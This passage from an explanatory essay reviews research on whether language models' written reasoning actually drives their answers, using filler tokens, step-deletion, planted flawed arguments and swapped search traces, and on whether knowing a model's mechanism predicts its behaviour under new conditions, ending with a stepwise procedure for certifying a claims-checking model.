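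Large models now benefit from dots without special training. Brauer and colleagues found that dots or similar filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on problems like the one with *x* and *y*, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose only from 21% to 24% when it had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The paper also cites an earlier result in which counting from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

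The researchers then looked for the intermediate values with a logit lens, which treats the state at a middle layer as if it were the final one and shows which token the model would predict from it. When DeepSeek V3 answered at once, the values appeared in successive layers, all at the position of the answer. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots therefore seem to spread the usual single-pass calculation over more positions, while written steps arrange it differently.

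The values at the dots also affected the answer. The researchers replaced the model's stored state at the dots with the state from a matching problem with a different *y*. The other problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th among the model's candidates, though the model gave that answer only 6.4% of the time.

### Steps that barely affect the answer

To measure individual steps, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, stop a model's reasoning right after a step and add the words "The final result is". They record how much probability the model gives to the answer it reached with its full reasoning, then repeat this with slightly different numbers in the step. They make the comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The step's score is

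½ (|*p*₁ − *p*₂| + |*q*₁ − *q*₂|)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities with the original and the altered step when the earlier steps are intact, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the same probabilities when they are not.

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.05 + 0.30) = 0.175. The model hardly needs this step when the earlier ones are intact, but the step can partly make up for them when they are not.

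On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's reasoning scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These low-scoring steps included calculations and some passages in which a model checks its own work.

However, the score can miss delayed effects, because the model has to answer right after the step. Writing "2 × 51 = 102" may not make the answer 164 any more likely yet, even if the model needs the 102 to reach 81. Later steps scored higher on average, as we would expect if the score undervalues early ones.

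Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy, but lost it quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. The model evidently did not have to read the low-scoring steps to answer. It may still have needed them to write the other steps, since deleting "102" leaves "81" in place even if the model used "102" to get "81".

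A training experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own chains with the lowest-scoring half removed, and it then wrote shorter chains from the start. The average length fell from 732 to 488 tokens on the mathematics problems, and accuracy stayed at 88%. So about a third of what the model used to write on these problems was unnecessary.

### Planting a flawed argument

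Han, Lee and Do (2026) changed the reasoning more drastically in *RFEval*. They started a model's chain of thought with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They tested twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law.

A model passes on a problem if it meets two conditions:

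- **Consistency.** The reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion, or the model explains why it changed course. This must hold both with and without the planted argument.
- **Influence.** The planted argument changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning, or its answer.

The models failed 49.7% of the time, mostly because they were inconsistent after the planted argument. In a typical silent correction, the text leads toward a wrong answer, but the model gives a different one without mentioning any error. The pass rate was lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%).

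The written reasoning may have produced more than half of all answers, because a model that drops a planted argument without comment may recalculate the answer in the steps it writes next. The second condition is also strict. A model that openly points out the flaw and returns to its original answer fails it, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed.

The same problem affects the comparison of training methods. Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers do little to encourage coherent written reasoning. But the pass rate would also fall if the models had become better at recovering from mistakes.

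### Training on traces from the wrong maze

If written steps help because of their content, training a model on irrelevant steps should not help it. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's group tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) by training networks with about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

Some of the training examples included a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the square with the lowest sum of the distance traveled so far and the estimated distance remaining. The trace records when the algorithm adds each square to its list of squares to explore and when it finishes with that square, so a program can check every line a network writes. In the "swapped" condition, each maze came with its own correct path but the trace for a different maze.

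The researchers later repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text. The table gives the share of correct paths on mazes like those in training and on an unfamiliar type with longer corridors.

| Training examples | Small network, familiar mazes | Small network, unfamiliar mazes | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
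| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

The small network trained on swapped traces wrote out a search of a different maze, then usually gave the right path through the maze it was given. The written search therefore cannot be how it found the path. The text may have helped in the same way as filler dots, by allowing the network more computation before it answered. When the researchers mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They think this suggests that the consistency of the training text matters more than its meaning.

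The result was different with Qwen3-8B. Training on paths alone did slightly better than training on swapped traces, so the irrelevant text did not help. Correct traces raised accuracy on the unfamiliar mazes by 21 points, so the meaning of the steps did seem to matter for this model, although paths alone did best on mazes with open caves. Valmeekam and colleagues still call the result largely consistent with the first, because swapped traces greatly improved on the untrained model's 1.3%.

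Even networks trained only on correct traces sometimes reached the right path after an invalid trace. On familiar mazes, 2.3% of the small network's correct paths came with an invalid trace. In a separate experiment with longer searches than any in training, the share was nearly half. A network can therefore reach a right answer without a valid trace, especially on unfamiliar problems.

Reinforcement learning raised the swapped-trace network's accuracy on familiar mazes from 83.3% to 99.5%, but all its traces remained invalid. The training rewarded only correct paths, so writing a relevant search earned no extra reward.

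### Replaying one version's reasoning in another

A model that has learned to write meaningful steps may still depend on them, even though a network can learn to do without them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies this with addition problems. It uses saved versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of training, including one after training on worked examples (the "early version" here) and one after reinforcement learning (the "final version").

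Both versions wrote out their reasoning for the same 100 sums of two- or four-digit numbers. Dalton then gave each version either its own reasoning or the other's, cut off just before the final answer, and let it finish.

| Reasoning supplied | Early version's accuracy | Final version's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| Written by the early version | 89% | 91% |
| Written by the final version | 96% | 95% |

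Which version wrote the reasoning mattered more than which version read it, and on these easy sums the reasoning made both versions less accurate. On ten sums that both versions could answer correctly without reasoning, the early version's reasoning had led to a wrong answer. When Dalton gave both versions that reasoning, the early version repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums and the final version on seven.

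This is clear evidence that the written text affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the model calculates from it, because finished reasoning may already state the total, which the model could copy. Stopping the reasoning after two thirds makes copying harder, but accuracy then fell to about 20%. The unfinished calculation evidently kept both versions from giving answers they could have given immediately.

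On a wider set of sums with up to six digits, reasoning did help. The final version got 93.1% right when it wrote out its steps and 86.9% when it did not, counting only sums for which it finished both responses. On harder sums, every version also did better with the final version's reasoning than with reasoning from earlier stages.

Dalton then stopped the model from reading back particular steps while it continued a calculation. Hiding the step that applied a carry changed the digit in that column about as often as hiding a random step. In the final version, hiding both that step and the one that had worked out the carry changed the digit significantly more often. The model could apparently recover the carry from either step, so tests that alter one step at a time can make useful steps look unused. But hiding both steps also disrupted other digits, so the effect was not limited to the carry.

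Dalton could also predict carries from the network's activations at least somewhat better than chance, but changing the carries in the activations did not reliably change the answer. For this model, the evidence that it uses the written carry is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it uses an internal one.

### Mumbling to jog the memory, or reasoning like a person

Kambhampati thinks that a chain of thought helps a model retrieve an answer. He compared it, in his interview with Quanta Magazine, to mumbling words to yourself to jog your memory, where it hardly matters which words they are. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, express the idea as an inequality. For a task *T*, there may be some additional text *A* such that

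P(the model solves *T*, given *T* and *A*) > P(the model solves *T*, given *T* alone)

On this view, training teaches a model to produce a suitable *A*, which does not have to make sense to anyone. Kambhampati and colleagues agree that the text improves answers and that some of it may read as sound reasoning, but they object to treating the text as a reason to trust the answer. In one of their experiments, people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept its wrong answers.

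Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the model reasons in its chain of thought as a person would, and points to the chain of thought OpenAI released for the unit distance problem. That document is a rewritten summary, so it can't show whether the model reasoned that way. Even the original text would not be enough without interventions, because a model trained on many written proofs would probably produce text that reads like a proof whether or not the text did the computing.

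The results with dots and swapped traces support Kambhampati's claim that text can help without meaning anything. They give less support to his claim about retrieval. DeepSeek V3 worked out values like 102 and 81 at the dots, and these depended on the numbers in the problem, so it was calculating even though the text didn't show it. Dalton's results, and the damage from deleting high-scoring steps, support Bubeck's view that the content matters. But we would also expect a system that continues text plausibly to repeat a wrong total from its own text.

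A more decisive test would change the written steps, much as causal abstraction changes internal variables. If someone changes the written 81 to 80, a model that calculates from the text should answer 3 × 80 − 79 = 161, while a model that has worked out the answer elsewhere should still answer 164. Zhao and colleagues changed numbers this way, but their score measures only how much the probability of the original answer rises or falls, not whether the new answer follows from the altered step.

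It is hard to say how far this applies to the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. Han and colleagues found that some commercial systems also block edits to the reasoning, and that models often treated a flawed argument placed in the conversation as the user's words instead of their own.

The results from open models are a reason for caution about concluding either that the written reasoning does the computing or that it doesn't. Dots did not help the commercial models of 2023 but do help several recent ones, while swapped traces helped a small network but not Qwen3-8B. Low-scoring steps were generally less common in larger models, yet they made up about a third of the reasoning of Kimi-K2.6, one of the largest open models. The difficulty of the problem may matter as much as the size of the model. Olmo could add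 most short numbers without any written reasoning, so its reasoning on those sums is weak evidence of how a stronger model uses written reasoning on a problem it cannot solve in a single pass.

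## What each kind of mechanism predicts for new situations

The way a model gets its answers matters most when the questions change. The argument for studying it runs as follows:

1. A test score is evidence only about questions that resemble the test.
2. A prior gives wrong answers where the usual correlation breaks.
3. An algorithm still gives right answers there.
4. Researchers can find out which of the two a model relies on.

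If all four premises are true, evidence about the mechanism can justify trusting a model on questions unlike any in the test.

### How far a test score reaches

Suppose a model is asked to check benefit claims against written rules. It either applies the rules or goes by what usually happens to similar claims. The usual outcome is correct for 95% of claims during testing, but for only 50% after the rules change. The earlier formula, *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*, gives the model's accuracy before and after the change.

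| Model | Before (*r* = 0.95) | After (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Never computes | 95% | 50% |
| Computes 60% of the time | 98% | 80% |
| Always computes, but slips on 5% of claims | 95% | 95% |

The model with the best test score loses 18 points under the new rules, while one with a lower score loses none. This assumes that the models compute answers as often as before and that the new rules are no harder for them.

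Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why short exams can work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every misunderstanding. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, would get every example wrong in the same way. These exam questions are a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand the concept in the same ways people do.

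The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even when they defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% at editing one. They also answered about 27% of yes-or-no questions about examples incorrectly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

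People can also state a rule and misapply it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites an earlier finding that people who know how to recognize even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd number. People and models may therefore differ only in degree.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

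They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would go next. It did so almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 on new systems, where 1 is a perfect score. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is now the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits. The network's predictions for the other points were poor.

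In a larger experiment, the researchers trained the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems, then had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law in all five samples.

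That comparison is not quite fair. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but in these simulations the mass has practically no effect on the planet's path, so the network could not infer it from the positions. The researchers partly made up for this by revealing two force values for each test orbit. The missing masses cannot explain the poor results for our own solar system, because there the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removed the effect of the planet's mass.

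A second experiment suggests that such networks instead learn only as much as they need to predict what comes next. Networks trained on records of the board game Othello chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it put pieces on the wrong squares, but the incorrect board often allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. These models could almost certainly state Newton's law, so part of the problem must have been that they didn't recognize that it applied.

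The failure to learn Newton's law can be avoided. The original network read each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate which were close together. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, it could read the force better than the dimensions.

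The network that saw 100 positions, which seems to have used a method more like Kepler's, predicted orbits better than the more Newtonian network. Liu and colleagues speculate that the more Newtonian one would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Every orbit in their data was around a star with the same gravitational pull, so training gave even that network no information about how the force changes with the star's mass.

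### Policies with surprising effects

The benefit-claims example assumes that errors appear where the usual expectation is wrong. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tests this on 40 published findings about the effects of policies. Some findings are obvious (expanding Medicaid increases the use of healthcare), and others are counter-intuitive (fining parents who collect their children late from daycare makes lateness more common). For 26 of the findings, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to classify the policy's effect as an increase, a decrease or no significant change.

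Averaged over five styles of prompt, the models did about equally well on obvious findings (68.2%) and counter-intuitive ones (69%). But one of those prompts included a made-up consensus that the policy had no effect, which badly misled the models. The pattern is clearer for the two plainest prompts. The last column, calculated from the published averages, combines obvious and ambiguous findings.

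| Prompt | Counter-intuitive findings | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 70% | 73% |
| Request to think step by step | 84% | 97% |

Thinking step by step removed slightly less than half of the errors on the counter-intuitive findings and about nine tenths of those on the other findings. The remaining errors were therefore mostly on the counter-intuitive findings.

This evidence is limited because only eight of the 26 findings were counter-intuitive, and the people who checked the labels agreed only modestly about which findings were surprising. The models also differed greatly, with GPT-5.2 getting 94.5% of the counter-intuitive questions right across all prompts and GPT-4.1 getting 43.2%. Taking the most common of ten answers raised average accuracy on these questions only from 69% to 71.9%, so most of the errors were consistent rather than random.

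The daycare study supports the claim that priors fail on surprising cases, but it does not show that an algorithm would succeed, because no stated rule determines how parents respond to a fine. A model might get the answer right by remembering the study, but it would then be relying on a specific prior instead of a general one.

### Weak points in the argument

An algorithm guarantees the right answer only to the problem it solves. In the drifting boat problem, o1 did the arithmetic correctly but used the method for a boat under power. So a model's ability to carry out a procedure isn't evidence that it will choose the right one.

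Priors are also useful when a question leaves something out. Whether a glass breaks when someone knocks it off a table depends on the height and the floor, and it is sensible to assume the usual ones. Studdiford and Lupyan gave everyday questions of this kind to 142 people and 46 language models. Irrelevant details affected both. For example, when asked whether something was still north of a person who had turned around, people were more accurate if it was a city than if it was a painting. People averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. So sensitivity to content is not, by itself, a reason to trust a model less than a person.

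A large enough set of heuristics could also cover every case that matters in practice. If a shop's prices never exceed three digits, a model that adds three-digit numbers correctly by combining heuristics is good enough for the shop. If an evaluator can foresee a change, testing the model on it directly is usually better than inferring the result from the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism is most useful for changes that nobody has foreseen or that are hard to test.

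The argument also depends on whether internal evidence from familiar questions predicts how the model behaves on unfamiliar ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. One test used the earlier example of price ranges in an unfamiliar currency format. They took the internal variable that the model seemed to compute for the altered question and inserted it into familiar questions. If the answers changed as the algorithm predicted, they expected the model to answer the altered question correctly.

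Given one right and one wrong answer, this method picked the right one 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's own confidence. It was the best method on eight of ten altered tasks, but its advantage was smaller on general-knowledge questions, where researchers knew little about the mechanism.

Results from small networks are more mixed. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 networks to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was correctly nested, or had neither property. A network could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy.

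The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are nested incorrectly. Some networks accepted these strings, as they would if they only counted parentheses, and others rejected them. Networks whose attention heads had tracked nesting errors in familiar strings usually rejected the new ones. But disabling some of these attention patterns made networks better at rejecting incorrect nesting. The patterns therefore helped predict which rule a network would follow, but they did not implement that rule.

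A few networks judged the new strings by the first parenthesis alone. They could not have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Researchers who study only familiar situations can easily miss a mechanism that affects answers only in new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) similarly found that simplified versions of small networks matched the originals on familiar data but matched them less well on new data.

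### Checking answers instead of mechanisms

When someone can check each answer, the mechanism may matter less. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gave Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which relies on complex statistical associations that nobody fully understands but seems to work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. But Mitchell also wants systems to get the right answers for the right reasons so that people can trust them, including where answers are hard to check.

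Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Like Bubeck's standard, this one is about results, but it covers every input to which the algorithm applies, so no finite test can show by itself that a system meets it.

Recent tests of AlphaFold show a case where judging a model by its results isn't enough. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered the part of a protein that holds a smaller molecule. In one test, they replaced every amino acid there with glycine, the smallest one, which removed most of the contacts that held the molecule. AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems still put the molecule in the same site. Across 285 pairs of proteins and molecules, AlphaFold 3 kept the molecule in the same position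 in more than half of the cases it had originally got right, even when bulky amino acids should have filled the site.

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 usually predicted the same overall shape for a single-chain protein after they changed 40% of its amino acids. With 20% changed, AlphaFold 3's average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a reliable prediction. Nobody has measured the real shape of most of these altered proteins, but the pattern also held for 15 proteins that experiments had shown to change shape after mutations in the regions the researchers altered.

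AlphaFold can still be very useful when a laboratory tests its predictions. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for molecules that bind to proteins, in which structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 led to about as many new molecules, of similar quality, as structures measured by experiment. Such a search can succeed despite many wrong candidates because experiments eliminate them. Someone who uses AlphaFold to predict the effect of a mutation, without an experiment, has no such check for errors.

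A reliable checker can only reject wrong answers, so the model still has to produce the right ones. Suppose a model has an independent 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt. With five attempts per problem and a perfect checker, it will solve about 97% of the problems. If a misleading prior instead makes it fail on the same half of the problems every time, it will solve only 50%. The mechanism therefore affects how often a checked system gives an answer.

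Some checks also come too late or cover too little. Measuring a policy's effects may take years. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem as stated, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

### Certifying one capability

An evaluator who has to certify the model that checks benefit claims could proceed in the following order, starting with the cheapest tests.

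1. **Define the task and look for a checker.** The evaluator writes down the rules, the range of claims and the cost of a wrong decision. If an ordinary program can check every decision, the evaluator mainly needs to measure how often the model produces one that passes. If not, the remaining steps matter more.

2. **Test new, typical claims several times each.** A low score ends the process. A high score justifies trust only on similar claims. Errors that vary between attempts suggest slips, which voting can reduce. The same wrong decision every time suggests a misleading prior or a misunderstood rule.

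3. **Compare conflict items with matched ordinary ones.** In half of the claims, the usual decision should be right, and in the other half a small detail should make it wrong. People should check that the claims are clear and equally difficult. Suppose the model scores 96% on the ordinary claims and 80% on the conflict items. If 5% of real claims are conflict items, we would expect about 95% accuracy, and if half are, 88%. This calculation requires no theory of the mechanism, only that real claims of each kind resemble the test claims. With 400 claims of each kind and accuracy around 90%, the margin of error for the gap is about 4 points.

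4. **Change the rules, the names and the length.** The evaluator starts with a comprehension check for each new rule. If accuracy then falls only under unusual rules, the certificate should cover only the usual ones. If it falls when names change, the model depends on their meanings, or the new names are harder to read. Longer claims need a comparison with the slip formula. A model that gets 90% of claims with ten conditions right should get about 81% right with twenty. A much steeper fall suggests a limit on length.

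5. **Edit the written reasoning, if the model allows it.** The evaluator changes an intermediate result, such as an applicant's total income, and sees whether the decision changes to match. If it does, reviewing the written steps can catch some errors. If it does not, the steps are a poor basis for approving a decision.

6. **Examine the internals, if the weights are available and the stakes justify the cost.** Swapping the internal value for income between two claims should change the decisions as the rules predict, while control swaps should not. The evaluator then uses this account to predict the results of a new test before running it. *Position* (2026) recommends changes that keep the supposed mechanism intact but break competing shortcuts. If the predictions are right, they support extending trust to similar changes. If they are wrong, the account may be mistaken, or the model may use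 a different mechanism on the new claims.

7. **State the limits and monitor the claims.** The certificate should specify the rules, lengths and types of claim that the tests covered, and claims outside those limits should go to a person. If conflict items become more common, the evaluator can recalculate the expected accuracy from step 3. If the developer replaces the model, the evaluator has to repeat the tests, because the new version may reach the same decisions in a different way.
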